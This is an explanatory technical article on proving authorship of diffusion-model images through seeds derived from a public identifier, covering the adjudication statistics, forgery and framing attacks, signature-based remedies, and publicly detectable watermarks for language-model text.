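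The function $f_i$ is HMAC with the hash function SHA3-256. HMAC hashes a message together with a key, then hashes the result with the key again. The key is normally secret, but here it is the public identifier. The output is a 256-bit seed, which the sampler $G$ turns into starting noise. To make her forty versions, Alice keeps $m$ and $e$ fixed and draws new bits forty times. She then archives $m$, $e$ and $r$ for the picture she likes.

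Some implementation details can undo the protection. HMAC pads short keys with zeros, so "alice" and "alice" followed by a zero byte produce the same seeds. If the register accepted both identifiers, Bob could take the second and use Alice's parameters to claim all her pictures. Requiring all identifiers to have the same length prevents this. The sampler also has to use the whole seed. If it keeps only 32 bits, Bob can try a few billion values of $r$ until his own identifier produces Alice's starting noise.

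The formula uses the prompt's embedding rather than its words. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 a short prompt becomes 77 × 1,024 = 78,848 decimal numbers, and another graphics card may round some of them differently. A difference in the last digit of one number changes the entire seed. Alice should therefore archive the exact embedding, about 315 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, along with the prompt.

She must also be able to set the seed. This is easy on her own computer, but a hosted service would have to accept a seed from her or compute it by the same formula. She can't protect old pictures either. If she made a picture last year with the seed 42, she would need bits $r$ for which HMAC outputs 42, and she has no practical way to find them.

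### Unchanged pictures and public parameters

Because $r$ is random, the seeds look like random numbers, and the starting noise has the same distribution as in ordinary use. The pictures are therefore just as good and as varied. Alice's starting noise can fall anywhere in the range, whereas Gaussian Shading with a fixed key confines a user to part of it. Her pictures also share no pattern that someone could find by averaging them. Lee and colleagues implemented this by replacing only the function that draws the starting noise.

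Alice can publish $i$, $m$, $e$ and $r$ without helping Bob claim her picture. He needs parameters that produce it under his own identifier, and Lee and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the hash function, that he can do no better than trial and error. Publishing does reveal her prompt, which the scheme doesn't protect, and Lee and colleagues suggest a time-stamped ledger as a possible way to protect prompts too. To stop Bob from framing Alice with a picture he made, a sensible register would store her public key next to her identifier, and a checker would accept a claim only with her signature.

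### How the adjudicator checks a claim

Suppose Bob posts a compressed and slightly rotated copy of Alice's picture. Alice submits his copy, her identifier, her parameters, and a transformation $t$ that turns the copy upright again. She also specifies an error bound $\alpha$ and a confidence level $1-\delta$ for the result. The adjudicator is a fixed procedure:

1. It computes the seed from $i$, $m$, $e$ and $r$ and regenerates the claimed original $J$.
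2. It applies $t$ to Bob's copy and encodes the result into a latent with the model's autoencoder.
3. It computes the similarity of the two latents, $T = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathcal{L}_J \cdot \mathcal{L}_I$, where $d$ is the number of entries (16,384 in Stable Diffusion 2.1).
4. It draws $n$ new starting noises at random, generates a picture from each with the same $m$ and $e$, and scores these pictures in the same way.
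5. It fits a curve to the $n$ scores and calculates $\hat q$, the share of the curve that lies at or above $T$.
6. It reports the upper bound $\hat q + \alpha$ to a judge.

The judge decides whether the bound is low enough and whether the transformation is reasonable. For example, the judge could reject a $t$ that matches Bob's picture to one small corner of Alice's.

For example, if the regenerated original has the four-entry latent $(2, -1, 0, 3)$ and the compressed copy has $(2, -1, 1, 2)$, the score is $(4 + 1 + 0 + 6)/4 = 2.75$. An unrelated picture with the latent $(-1, 2, 1, 0)$ scores $-1$. Over thousands of entries, the positive and negative products of unrelated pictures nearly cancel, so their scores are close to zero.

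The fresh pictures in the fourth step show what a random forger, who knows Alice's prompt and settings but has to guess the starting noise, would get. If none of these pictures comes anywhere near $T$, Alice's match is unlikely to be luck.

### From a few thousand pictures to one in a quadrillion

To show directly that a random forger succeeds less than once in $2^{50}$ attempts, the adjudicator would have to generate at least $2^{50}$ pictures, about a quadrillion. It avoids this by assuming that the scores follow a generalized normal distribution, whose density is proportional to

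$$\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{|x-\mu|}{\gamma}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre, $\gamma$ sets the width and $\beta$ the shape. With $\beta = 2$ this is the ordinary bell curve, and a smaller $\beta$ makes extreme scores more likely. On a bell curve, the probability of a score at least eight standard deviations above the mean is below $2^{-50}$. With $\beta = 1$, a score would have to be 24 standard deviations above the mean to be about as rare.

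The adjudicator finds the three values that make the observed scores most probable. The error in such a fit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but a small error in the fit becomes a larger one in the tail. In the proof by Lee and colleagues, the error in $q$ is roughly

$$\Delta q \approx q \,\ln\frac{1}{q}\, \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

For $q = 2^{-50}$ the factor $\ln(1/q)$ is about 35. To cancel it, $n$ has to grow with its square, which gives the number of fresh pictures:

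$$n = \ln^2\!\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For an error of $2^{-50}$ and a confidence of 0.999, this is $\ln^2(2^{50}) \times \ln(1000) = 34.66^2 \times 6.91$, or about 8,300 pictures. The proof establishes only how fast $n$ must grow, and Lee and colleagues set the constant factor to 1.

| Error $\alpha$ | Pictures with a fitted curve | Pictures without one |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 332 | at least 1,024 |
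| $2^{-30}$ | 2,987 | at least 1.1 billion |
| $2^{-50}$ | 8,297 | at least 1.1 quadrillion |

This is feasible but slow. Goren and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for a fifty-step inversion with Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a consumer graphics card, and 12.7 seconds with the larger SDXL. If generating a picture takes about as long, one verdict at $2^{-50}$ would take seven and a half hours with the smaller model and 29 hours with the larger one. Running several cards in parallel would shorten this.

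Lee and colleagues checked the curve with 100 random prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the fitted curve and the observed scores. The gap averaged 0.012, so the curve's estimate of the share of pictures below any given score was off by at most about 1.2 percentage points on average. The check does not show how well the curve describes events as rare as $2^{-50}$.

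### Repeating the verdict

A corrupt operator could bias the result by picking fresh starting noises that favour one side. To prevent this, the adjudicator hashes all its inputs and uses the hash as the seed for its own random numbers. Anyone with the model can then generate the same 8,300 pictures and get the same bound, so nobody has to trust the operator.

A claimant can still influence the random numbers by slightly changing an input, such as the angle in $t$ or the value of $\alpha$. Each change produces a new sample and a slightly different bound. The claimant needs thousands of generations for each attempt and can only exploit sampling error, but a court should still set $\alpha$ and $\delta$ itself.

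Graphics cards also limit repeatability. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) used six models to generate pictures one at a time and then in batches, with the same prompts and seeds. When they repeated a run on the same card with the same batch, every picture was identical to the last bit. In batches of eight, no SDXL picture exactly matched the one generated alone. The differences were small. On a perceptual distance scale where 0 means identical, they averaged 0.013 and reached at most 0.097. Changing the card had about as large an effect as changing the batch.

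For SDXL, differences this small should barely change the similarity score, but they could change the verdict when the score is very close to the judge's limit. Two people will get exactly the same bound only if the rules also specify the graphics card, software and batch size.

Batching changes the output of other models more. With one diffusion model running at 8-bit precision, Conde and colleagues found that the structural similarity between a picture generated alone and the same picture generated in a batch fell to 0.68, where 1 means identical. If a hosted service processed Alice's request together with seven strangers' requests, the adjudicator might need their prompts to reproduce her picture. On her own computer, she can generate pictures one at a time and record which graphics card she used.

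### Tests on edited pictures

Lee and colleagues tested the adjudicator with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, in 48 configurations with 100 prompts each. They used untouched pictures and pictures altered by noise, JPEG compression, small geometric changes or regeneration, in which a diffusion model partly redraws the picture. The simulated judge accepted a claim if the upper bound was below a set limit of $2^{-10}$, $2^{-30}$ or $2^{-50}$. For the strictest limit, they set $\alpha$ to half the limit and $\delta$ to 0.0001, which by their formula requires about 11,500 fresh pictures per claim.

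The judge wrongly rejected only one genuine claim, in the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 at the limit of $2^{-50}$ with JPEG quality 10, which leaves obvious blocks in a picture. Another picture, compressed to quality 1, still scored 8.6, enough to pass at the same limit. No unrelated picture passed.

Some of the other edits were very mild. The added noise had a variance of at most 9. If that refers to the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a typical pixel changed by about three levels, which is barely visible. Goren and colleagues tested NoisePrints with noise of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, around 25 times as much. The geometric changes were also small:

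| Change | Largest amount tested |
|---|---|
| Zoom | 2% |
| Shift | 2% of the width or height |
| Rotation | 3 degrees |
| Shear | 2 degrees |

Lee and colleagues also assumed that the adjudicator knew exactly how to reverse each of these changes. In a real dispute, Alice would have to estimate the transformation from Bob's copy, and a slightly wrong angle would lower the score. The standard software that Goren and colleagues used to realign pictures for NoisePrints would probably work here, but nobody has reported trying it.

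The experiments leave out much of what people do to pictures, such as cropping out half the image, mirroring it, pasting part of it into a collage or photographing it on a screen. They also leave out image editors that replace an object or change the style on request. They don't cover video or newer image models such as FLUX, although Goren and colleagues did test their method on FLUX.

Against an attacker who makes small, targeted changes to the latent, Lee and colleagues offer a proof instead of an experiment. If Bob adds a change $v$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the latent $\mathcal{L}$, the score falls by at most $\varepsilon\|\mathcal{L}\|/d$. The score of the untouched latent with itself is $\|\mathcal{L}\|^2/d$, so

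$$\frac{\mathrm{Sim}(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{L}+v)}{\mathrm{Sim}(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{L})} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mathcal{L}\|}.$$

A change a tenth as long as the latent therefore lowers the score by at most a tenth. With NoisePrints, Bob can target only the part of the picture that correlates with the starting noise. Here the adjudicator compares the picture with a copy of itself, so Bob can lower the score only by changing the picture. The weakness is that changes viewers hardly notice, such as a rotation, can alter the latent a lot. Lee and colleagues describe finding a score that tolerates such distortions as an open problem.

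### Pictures that hardly depend on the seed

Everything so far depends on different seeds producing clearly different pictures. Lee and colleagues tested this with 30 prompts and 30 starting noises per prompt. On average, the distance between two finished latents was 4.27 times the distance between their starting noises, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so pictures from different seeds stay far apart for typical prompts.

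This fails if the model has memorised a picture. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes prompts from the training data that yield near-identical copies of the training image whatever the seed. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) shows the same for a model that generates chest X-rays. A prompt containing the report text "Previous mild pulmonary edema has resolved" gave nearly the same X-ray every time, while another prompt gave varied ones.

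If Alice generates a picture with such a prompt, she will have trouble proving that she did. The adjudicator regenerates her picture correctly, but the fresh pictures are near copies too, so their scores are as high as hers. A near copy can even score higher than an exact match. In the example with four entries, the original $(2, -1, 0, 3)$ scores 3.5 against itself, while a fresh copy with a little more contrast, $(2.2, -1.1, 0, 3.3)$, scores 3.85. If half of the fresh pictures score above Alice's, the adjudicator reports that a random forger would succeed half of the time, and the judge has to reject her true claim.

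This is a reasonable verdict, because anyone who types the prompt gets practically the same picture. The scheme stores Alice's identity in the seed, so a picture that doesn't depend on the seed can't carry her identity. If her file matches the output of her parameters bit for bit, that is some extra evidence, but Bob can destroy that evidence by saving the picture again.

Memorisation can make the prompt uncertain as well. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 20 pictures for each of 500 memorised prompts. Six related prompts produced nearly identical pictures in the same order, so it is hard to tell from one of these pictures which of the six prompts its author typed.

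A reference picture can have a similar effect. Suppose Alice uploads a photograph of her street and asks the model to make the sky a little darker. The photograph determines nearly everything in the result, and a new seed changes only small details. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar et al., 2026) reports that several recent models, including one that edits reference pictures, produce little variety. FLUX.1-dev gave very similar images even for the short prompt "a portrait photo of a woman".

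Alice may still be able to prove authorship of such portraits. If they share a pose and background but differ in the face and hair, the fresh scores will cluster around some high value instead of zero, and hers may still be far above them. Nobody has measured how often the gap is large enough. She can check her own picture by running the adjudicator before she publishes it, as Lee and colleagues recommend. If the result is poor, she can change the prompt or give the reference picture less weight.

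Bhat and colleagues propose restoring variety by pushing the model's internal features apart while it generates several pictures at once. This should make Alice's claim easier to prove, but each picture would also depend on the starting noise of the others in the batch. She would have to derive the starting noise for every picture from her identifier and archive the parameters of the whole batch.

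The same effect protects Alice when Bob uses her picture as his reference. He can ask a model for a minimal change, with a seed properly derived from his own identifier, and get something that looks just like her picture. But the adjudicator gives the model the same reference picture for all its fresh samples, which also resemble her picture, so Bob's match isn't evidence that he is the author.

When the fitted curve is in doubt, Lee and colleagues count matches directly, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and works for any model. But the result is much weaker. If none of 8,300 fresh pictures matches, the adjudicator can say with 99.9% confidence only that a random forger succeeds less than once in about 1,200 attempts. The adjudicator would have to generate millions of pictures to rule out a forger who can make a million attempts.

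### Comparison with hidden seeds

NoisePrints also uses the starting noise to link a picture to its author, but hides the seed. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches.

| | NoisePrints | Identity-bound seed |
|---|---|---|
| What the author keeps secret | The seed | Nothing |
| What the checker needs | The autoencoder | The complete model |
| What the checker compares the picture with | Its starting noise | A regenerated copy |
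| Work for one check | Less than a second for an image | Thousands of generations |
| Result | Pass or fail | An upper bound on the chance of a random match |

They favor a public scheme mainly because it has no secret to leak and doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. They also argue that only time stamps can settle rival NoisePrints claims, because anyone can generate a secret that fits a given noise. This overstates the problem, since NoisePrints hashes its seeds and has a dispute protocol that settles many rival claims without time stamps. But with an identity-bound seed, Bob can't plant his own mark, because the adjudicator looks for a regenerated picture instead of a trace of noise.

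Their second argument is that NoisePrints cannot guarantee that a genuine picture will pass, as its failure on the plain company logo showed. An identity-bound seed may do better there, since the adjudicator compares one logo with another. But if every seed produces a small emblem on a white background, the fresh pictures will score highly too. Lee and colleagues did not report a test with such logos.

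Lee and colleagues' scheme is at a disadvantage when the model is private, because the adjudicator has to run the model. They suggest that a trusted party with confidential access could run the adjudicator, while everything else stays public. Outsiders could then no longer reproduce the verdict and would have to trust that party's report.

Archiving a public model like SDXL takes several gigabytes, but Alice needs only one copy for all the pictures she made with it. An author who uses NoisePrints needs to keep only the seed and a copy of the much smaller autoencoder.

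## How far the proof against forgery reaches

Lee and colleagues prove that Bob cannot claim Alice's picture under his own identifier any faster than by trial and error. The proof assumes an ideal adjudicator that has the exact probability of a chance match. The real adjudicator has to estimate that probability from a few thousand pictures, and Bob may also choose an attack that the proof doesn't cover.

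### The forgery game

The proof describes a game between Bob and a referee who plays Alice:

1. Bob picks the settings $m$ and the prompt embedding $e$.
2. The referee draws the random bits $r$, generates a picture $I$ under Alice's identifier $i$, and gives Bob the picture, the identifier and all the parameters.
3. Bob may compute the seed function up to $Q$ times. He then submits an identifier $j$ and parameters $(\tilde m, \tilde e, \tilde r)$, which yield a picture $J$.

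Bob wins if $j \neq i$ and a random seed $u$ would hardly ever match Alice's picture as well as his seed does:

$$\Pr_u\big[\mathrm{Sim}(L_{\tilde m}(\tilde e, G(u)),\, I) \geq \mathrm{Sim}(J, I)\big] \leq p_r.$$

The judge sets the limit $p_r$, for example at $2^{-50}$. Bob may use any prompt, but a clever prompt alone doesn't help him. If the prompt makes every picture look like Alice's, a random seed does as well as his, so he loses.

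The theorem is that every efficient attacker wins with probability at most

$$Q \cdot p_r + \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the security parameter of the seed function. It needs no assumption about the diffusion model.

### Two ways to win

Bob's seed either equals Alice's or differs from it, and the proof treats the two cases separately.

If the seeds are equal, Bob has found a collision, because his identifier differs from Alice's. Lee and colleagues assume that nobody can find collisions across identifiers, even with keys they choose themselves. The usual guarantee for a pseudorandom function would not be enough, since it requires a secret key and the identifiers are public. With 256-bit seeds, a random try matches Alice's seed with probability $2^{-256}$.

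If the seeds differ, Bob has steered the function to one of the few other seeds that give a good match. For any identifier and parameters he submits, at most a share $p_r$ of all seeds is good enough. He can't pick the seed directly, only the inputs from which the function computes it. The assumption that he cannot aim is called *correlation intractability*. Let $R$ be a relation between inputs and outputs in which each input goes with at most a share $\rho$ of the possible outputs. A function $f$ is correlation intractable for $R$ if every efficient attacker who evaluates it at most $Q$ times satisfies

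$$\Pr\big[x \leftarrow \mathcal{A} : (x, f(x)) \in R\big] \leq Q \cdot \rho + \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

With $\rho = p_r$, this is the bound in the theorem. The added step in the proof is that anyone could play the referee, run Bob's method and use his answer to violate the assumption. This half of the theorem therefore nearly restates its assumption.

The assumption cannot hold for every rare relation. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2008), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, considered a family of functions $f_s$, each with a public description $s$, and defined the relation

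$$R = \{(s, f_s(s))\}.$$

The relation pairs each input with at most one output, so a truly random function would almost never satisfy it. But anyone who knows $s$ can satisfy it every time by submitting $s$ as the input. Canetti and colleagues used this trick to build signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a truly random function but insecure with every real one. They call these schemes "unnatural". They leave open whether the property is achievable when inputs and outputs are short compared with the function's description. That open case doesn't cover Alice, whose prompt embedding alone takes 315 kilobytes, far more than a description of HMAC-SHA3.

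Lee and colleagues therefore assume correlation intractability only for the relations in their game, one for each picture Alice might make. These relations depend on what a diffusion model draws and have no obvious connection with how SHA-3 works, so the trick with $s$ doesn't apply to them. Still, the known constructions that need only standard assumptions cover restricted classes of relations. Lee and colleagues consider their assumption about as well supported as the common practice of treating a hash function as random.

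### How many tries Bob can afford

At $p_r = 2^{-50}$, an attacker who makes $2^{30}$ random tries succeeds with a probability of about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. On average, an attacker needs $2^{50}$ tries to succeed. Cryptographers usually aim for $2^{128}$, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ times as many, and Goren and colleagues chose the same level for NoisePrints.

Bob has to find out what picture each seed produces, as well as compute hashes. At the earlier estimate of 3.2 seconds per picture, $2^{50}$ tries would take one graphics card 115 million years. If he only had to compute hashes, fifty bits would be far too few, because a card that computes ten billion hashes a second would get through $2^{50}$ in 31 hours.

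However, the theorem counts evaluations of the seed function, not finished pictures, and Bob may be able to avoid generating most of the pictures. NoisePrints works because a picture resembles its starting noise, so Bob could compute the noise for each seed, compare it with Alice's picture, and run the model only on the closest matches. Each comparison takes about 0.18 milliseconds. The last column below is a best case for Bob because it leaves out the time to generate the noise and assumes this shortcut misses no good seeds, which nobody seems to have tested.

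| Tries | Chance of success | Time if he generates every picture | Time if he only compares noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ | $2^{-30}$ | 39 days | 3 minutes |
| $2^{30}$ | $2^{-20}$ | 110 years | 2.3 days |
| $2^{40}$ | $2^{-10}$ | 113,000 years | 6.3 years |
| $2^{50}$ | 63% | 115 million years | 6,500 years |

These times are for one card. A thousand cards could make $2^{50}$ comparisons in six and a half years. The comparison took half as long for SDXL, even though its noise has four times as many entries, which suggests that most of the measured time was fixed overhead. Better software might therefore cut the time further.

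Transformations give Bob extra chances. If he tries a thousand rotations and crops for each picture, the bound rises a thousandfold, and $2^{30}$ tries succeed with probability up to about $2^{-10}$. Lee and colleagues rely on the judge to reject unreasonable transformations.

Bob also has only one target in the game. Lee and colleagues don't work through the case in which he could claim any picture in an archive of a million, but the same reasoning applies. He can compare each picture he generates with the whole archive, which multiplies the bound by a million. About $2^{30}$ generated pictures could then be enough, which a thousand cards could produce in 40 days. His match wouldn't have to look like a copy, because a $2^{-50}$ event on a bell curve is only eight standard deviations above the mean. A judge should therefore also compare the regenerated picture with the disputed one by eye.

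A stricter adjudicator could set the limit at $2^{-128}$. The formula for the number of fresh pictures then gives about 54,000, which would take two days on one graphics card. The extra computation is practical, but the result is only as reliable as the curve the adjudicator fits to the scores.

### How far to trust the fitted curve

Without a fitted curve, 8,300 fresh pictures support a limit of only about $2^{-10}$. The remaining factor of $2^{40}$, about a trillion, has to come from the curve.

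Lee and colleagues tested how well the curve extrapolates. For each of 100 prompts, they fitted it to 1,024 scores, generated another 131,072 pictures, and compared the curve with the actual frequencies of the highest scores, where the true share was between $2^{-17}$ and $2^{-16}$. The curve typically overestimated a random forger's chances by a factor of about 1.6, but for the worst prompt it underestimated them by a factor of 3.7. The upper bound that the judge sees was too high for every prompt, by a factor of 4 to 16, which makes forgery harder.

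This is good evidence for moderately rare events. But for each prompt, only the top one or two of the 131,072 pictures fall into the tested range, so the actual frequencies are uncertain. Events at $2^{-50}$ are also 8.6 billion times rarer than the rarest events tested.

The mathematical argument for the curve is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues assume that the scores have a *sub-exponential* tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme score falls at least exponentially as the score grows. They derive this from the condition that each latent entry is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of some bell curve. A norm $K$ measures the size of these tails. It is the smallest positive number for which an entry $X$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,e^{X^2/K^2} \leq 2$. They estimated $K$ from 8,192 pictures per prompt and found values between 9.4 and 17.5 for Stable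 Diffusion 2.1, with 12.17 for the prompt they show in detail.

Their lemma then bounds how far a score $T$ strays from its mean:

$$\Pr\big[|T - \mathbb{E}T| \geq t\big] \leq 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t}{2CK^2}\right).$$

Lee and colleagues leave the constant $C$ unspecified, but it is at least 1. They don't put numbers into the formula. Their heavily compressed JPEG scored 8.6, which they count as a match at the $2^{-50}$ limit. With a mean of zero and the most favourable constant, $C = 1$, the bound is

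$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{8.6}{2 \times 12.17^2}\right) = 2e^{-0.029} \approx 1.94.$$

The bound on the probability is 1.94, which provides no information because a probability can't exceed 1. The score would have to exceed 205 for the bound to drop below 1, and reach about 10,500 for it to drop to $2^{-50}$.

A sharper version of the lemma assumes that distant latent entries are nearly independent and that all entries are bounded. The exponent in its bound then grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries, 16,384, which could easily be enough to reach $2^{-50}$. But the bound also contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can tell from the formula whether it does.

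Requiring a sub-exponential tail also rules out very little. Every bounded quantity has one, and pixel values are bounded, so even a model that occasionally outputs a copy of Alice's picture would satisfy the condition. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the curve they fit is an additional modelling choice that does not follow from the lemma.

### One near copy in a million

Suppose that for some prompt, one seed in $2^{20}$ gives a near copy of Alice's picture, perhaps because a newer model has partly memorised it. Bob searches under his own identifier and expects to find such a seed after about a million pictures, which take him 39 days on one card. The chance that even one of the adjudicator's 8,300 pictures is a near copy is

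$$\frac{8{,}300}{2^{20}} \approx 0.8\%.$$

In the other 99.2% of cases, the adjudicator fits its curve to ordinary scores and can report that a random forger would succeed less than once in $2^{50}$ attempts, when the true rate is once in $2^{20}$. It then accepts Bob's false claim. The theorem still holds, because Bob would lose against an adjudicator that knew the true probability.

Nobody has measured how often image models behave this way. But a sampler that uses only 32 bits of the seed has the same effect for every prompt, and the adjudicator has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of noticing.

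Lee and colleagues offer several replies to doubts about the curve. One is that the judge sees a conservative upper bound, which includes a margin for sampling error ($2^{-51}$ at the strictest limit). This margin is useful if the curve is roughly right, but it can't correct an estimate that is too low by a factor of a billion.

The paper also considers a dishonest model provider who builds in near copies for certain prompts. It argues that if the copies are very rare, Bob can't trigger them, and if they are common, they show up among the adjudicator's samples. This argument works at both extremes but not at a rate in between, such as $2^{-20}$. At that rate, Bob has a good chance of triggering a copy in a million tries, while the adjudicator, who draws only 8,300 samples, will probably see none.

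A provider could make the gap much wider. Suppose the model outputs a copy whenever forty particular noise entries are all positive, which happens with probability $2^{-40}$. Bob can find such noise without running the model, by computing seeds and checking forty signs. This might take him hours, while the adjudicator would almost certainly never see a copy. A judge should therefore accept only well-known models whose publisher has no stake in the dispute.

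Dropping the curve and counting matches directly fully answers the problem. To certify a limit $q_0$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, the adjudicator needs $\ln(1/\delta)/q_0$ fresh pictures without a match. Lee and colleagues consider this practical down to about $2^{-20}$. Certifying that limit at 99.9% confidence takes 7.2 million pictures, or about nine months on one card. A forger facing the same limit needs only about a million tries on average, so the adjudicator does about seven times as much work. At $2^{-10}$ the check takes about six hours, but a forger can expect to succeed within an hour.

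### Altered pictures and faded copies

In the game, the referee fixes the disputed picture before Bob makes his attempts, but in a real dispute Bob can also alter it. He could generate any picture under his own identifier, blend a faint trace of it into Alice's, and submit the result as the disputed picture. This is harder than planting a NoisePrints seed, but not impossible.

If the latent entries were independent draws from a standard bell curve, a picture would score about 1 against itself, and unrelated pictures would have scores with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{16{,}384} = 0.0078$. The $2^{-50}$ limit is about eight standard deviations, or 0.0625, so a trace at about 6% strength could pass. In real latents neighbouring entries are correlated, so Bob would need a stronger trace. Alice can defend herself as in the NoisePrints dispute protocol, by submitting her unaltered original,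 because her parameters match both versions while Bob's match only his.

The adjudicator's comparison also differs slightly from the one in the proof. The game compares fresh pictures with the disputed picture, while Lee and colleagues' procedure compares them with the claimant's regenerated original. This makes little difference to an honest claim, since the two pictures are nearly the same, but it could help Bob.

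Suppose Alice's picture has the four-entry latent $I = (2, -1, 0, 3)$. Bob gives the picture to a model as a reference and asks for a faded version, using a seed derived from his own identifier. If fading halves the latent, he gets $J = (1, -0.5, 0, 1.5)$, and other seeds give almost the same result.

| Comparison | Score of fresh pictures | Score of Bob's claim |
|---|---|---|
| With the disputed picture, as in the game | about 1.75 | 1.75 |
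| With Bob's regenerated picture, as in the procedure | about 0.875 | 1.75 |

In the game, Bob's seed does no better than any other and he loses. But in the procedure, his claim scores twice as high as all the fresh pictures, so the fitted curve makes it look extremely unlikely to be luck. This conclusion rests only on arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on a real model. A simple fix is to compare the fresh pictures with the disputed one, as Lee and colleagues already do in their formula for counting matches directly.

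### Framing under a public identifier

Bob can frame Alice without any search by generating a hateful picture under her public identifier and publishing the parameters. The adjudicator regenerates the picture exactly and correctly finds that a chance match is extremely unlikely. Those parameters do produce the picture, and the seed does come from her identifier, but neither fact shows that she ran the model.

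The game excludes this attack by requiring $j \neq i$, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Lee and colleagues write that only the true generator can submit a claim that passes, but they prove only that Bob can't make a picture generated under Alice's identifier pass under a different identifier.

The simplest remedy is to register a public key for Alice and require her signature on every claim. She signs the hash of the disputed picture together with her identifier, her parameters and the transformation. Bob can still generate a picture under her name, but he can't submit a valid claim for it. The generation process stays the same, so she can also add signatures for pictures she made before she had a key.

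The signature shows that Alice chose to claim the content, but not that she ran the model. If Carol generates a beautiful picture under Alice's identifier, Alice can sign a claim to it. Alice can also disown a hateful picture she made by refusing to sign a claim and pointing out that anyone could have used her identifier.

A stronger remedy uses the private key in the generation itself. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, describe such a function as the public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the private key can compute its value, but anyone with the public key can verify it. Alice could compute a value $v$ and a proof $\pi$ from her parameters, and hash the value into the seed:

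$$(v, \pi) = \mathsf{VRF}(sk, (m, e, r)), \qquad u = H(pk, m, e, r, v).$$

To check a claim, the adjudicator verifies $\pi$ with Alice's public key $pk$, recomputes the seed and continues as before. Bob can't compute $v$ for a hateful prompt, so he can't generate a new picture that passes as Alice's. Carol can't generate one for Alice either, unless Alice supplies the seed. Publishing $v$ and $\pi$ for one picture doesn't help anyone compute them for another.

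The function must allow only one value for each input. *RFC 9381*, the published specification, calls this *full uniqueness*: even an attacker who chooses the public key cannot find an input with valid proofs for two different values. Some signature schemes also allow only one valid signature per message, and Alice could use such a signature as $v$.

The outer hash $H$ protects Alice from a forger, Bob, who picks his own key. Bob knows his private key, so he can predict the function's values, and only some constructions are designed to stay unpredictable when someone generates a key dishonestly. But each of his attempts still has to pass through $H$, and the bound $Q \cdot p_r$ applies again if $H$ is correlation intractable.

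The hash must also include the public key $pk$. If Alice's seed were just the hash of an RSA signature, Bob could use key substitution to register a key under which her signature is also valid. He would then get her seed and could claim her picture without any search. With $pk$ in the hash, his key produces a different seed.

Both remedies give up the advantage of having no secret, since a thief who steals Alice's key can frame her. Bob can also frame her without her key by editing one of her genuine pictures. If he pastes an offensive symbol over 1% of it, about 99% of the latent stays nearly the same, and the picture will probably still match her parameters. The regenerated original reveals the change, but only if the judge looks at it. Requiring Alice's signature on the exact disputed file would prevent Bob from submitting the edited picture as her claim.

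Signed claims could use existing formats such as C2PA, but no published scheme appears to derive an image's starting noise from a verifiable random function or a unique signature. The closest is the zero-knowledge proof that Goren and colleagues designed for NoisePrints. Anyone can type that proof's public string, so to prevent framing, the string would have to contain Alice's public key, and her proof would have to show that she knows the matching private key.

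## Watermarks that carry a digital signature

A signature attached to a file disappears when someone retypes the text or takes a screenshot of the picture. A secret-key watermark stays in the content, but anyone who can check it can usually also forge it. Several researchers have tried to avoid both problems by hiding a digital signature in the words or pixels. Anyone could then check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could create it.

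### Spelling out a signature in text

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) describes a way for a company to watermark its model's text so that anyone can check for the watermark. A patient who wonders whether AI wrote a medical summary may not want to send it to the company for checking, and a company accused of producing harmful text should not be the only one able to test it.

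The company keeps a private key $sk$ and publishes the matching public key and a random string $r$. It uses three hash functions, $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$. To mark a text, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes a first block $t$ of, say, 16 characters in the ordinary way.
2. The company signs a hash of this block, $\sigma = \mathsf{Sign}(sk, H_1(r \,\|\, t))$.
3. It adds some redundancy to the signature, so that a reader can correct errors, and scrambles the result with another hash of the block: $c = H_2(r \,\|\, t) \oplus \mathsf{Encode}(\sigma)$. The symbol $\oplus$ means that a 1 in the first string flips the corresponding bit of the second.
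4. The model proposes the next 16 characters. If they hash to the next bit of $c$ under $H_3$, the program keeps them. Otherwise the model tries again. This continues until the text contains every bit of $c$.

Suppose the next bit is 1 and the model generates "the sea was grey", which hashes to 0. The program rejects it. The model then generates "the sea was calm", which hashes to 1, and the program moves on to the next bit. Each bit takes two attempts on average.

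A checker treats 16 characters as the possible first block and hashes the blocks after them to read off $c$. It then removes the scrambling, corrects errors and verifies the signature. If this fails, it moves one character along and starts again. The checker does not need the model or the prompt.

The method depends on the model having enough choice. Fairoze and colleagues assume that every block has a *min-entropy* of at least $\alpha$ bits, which means that no particular block is likelier than $2^{-\alpha}$:

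$$\max_x \Pr[\text{next block} = x] \leq 2^{-\alpha}.$$

They prove that the hash then divides the possible blocks almost evenly between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 20$, the split is within 0.22 percentage points of even, except with a probability of about two in a million. To anyone without the public key, the bits of $c$ look like coin flips, so marked text is practically indistinguishable from ordinary text.

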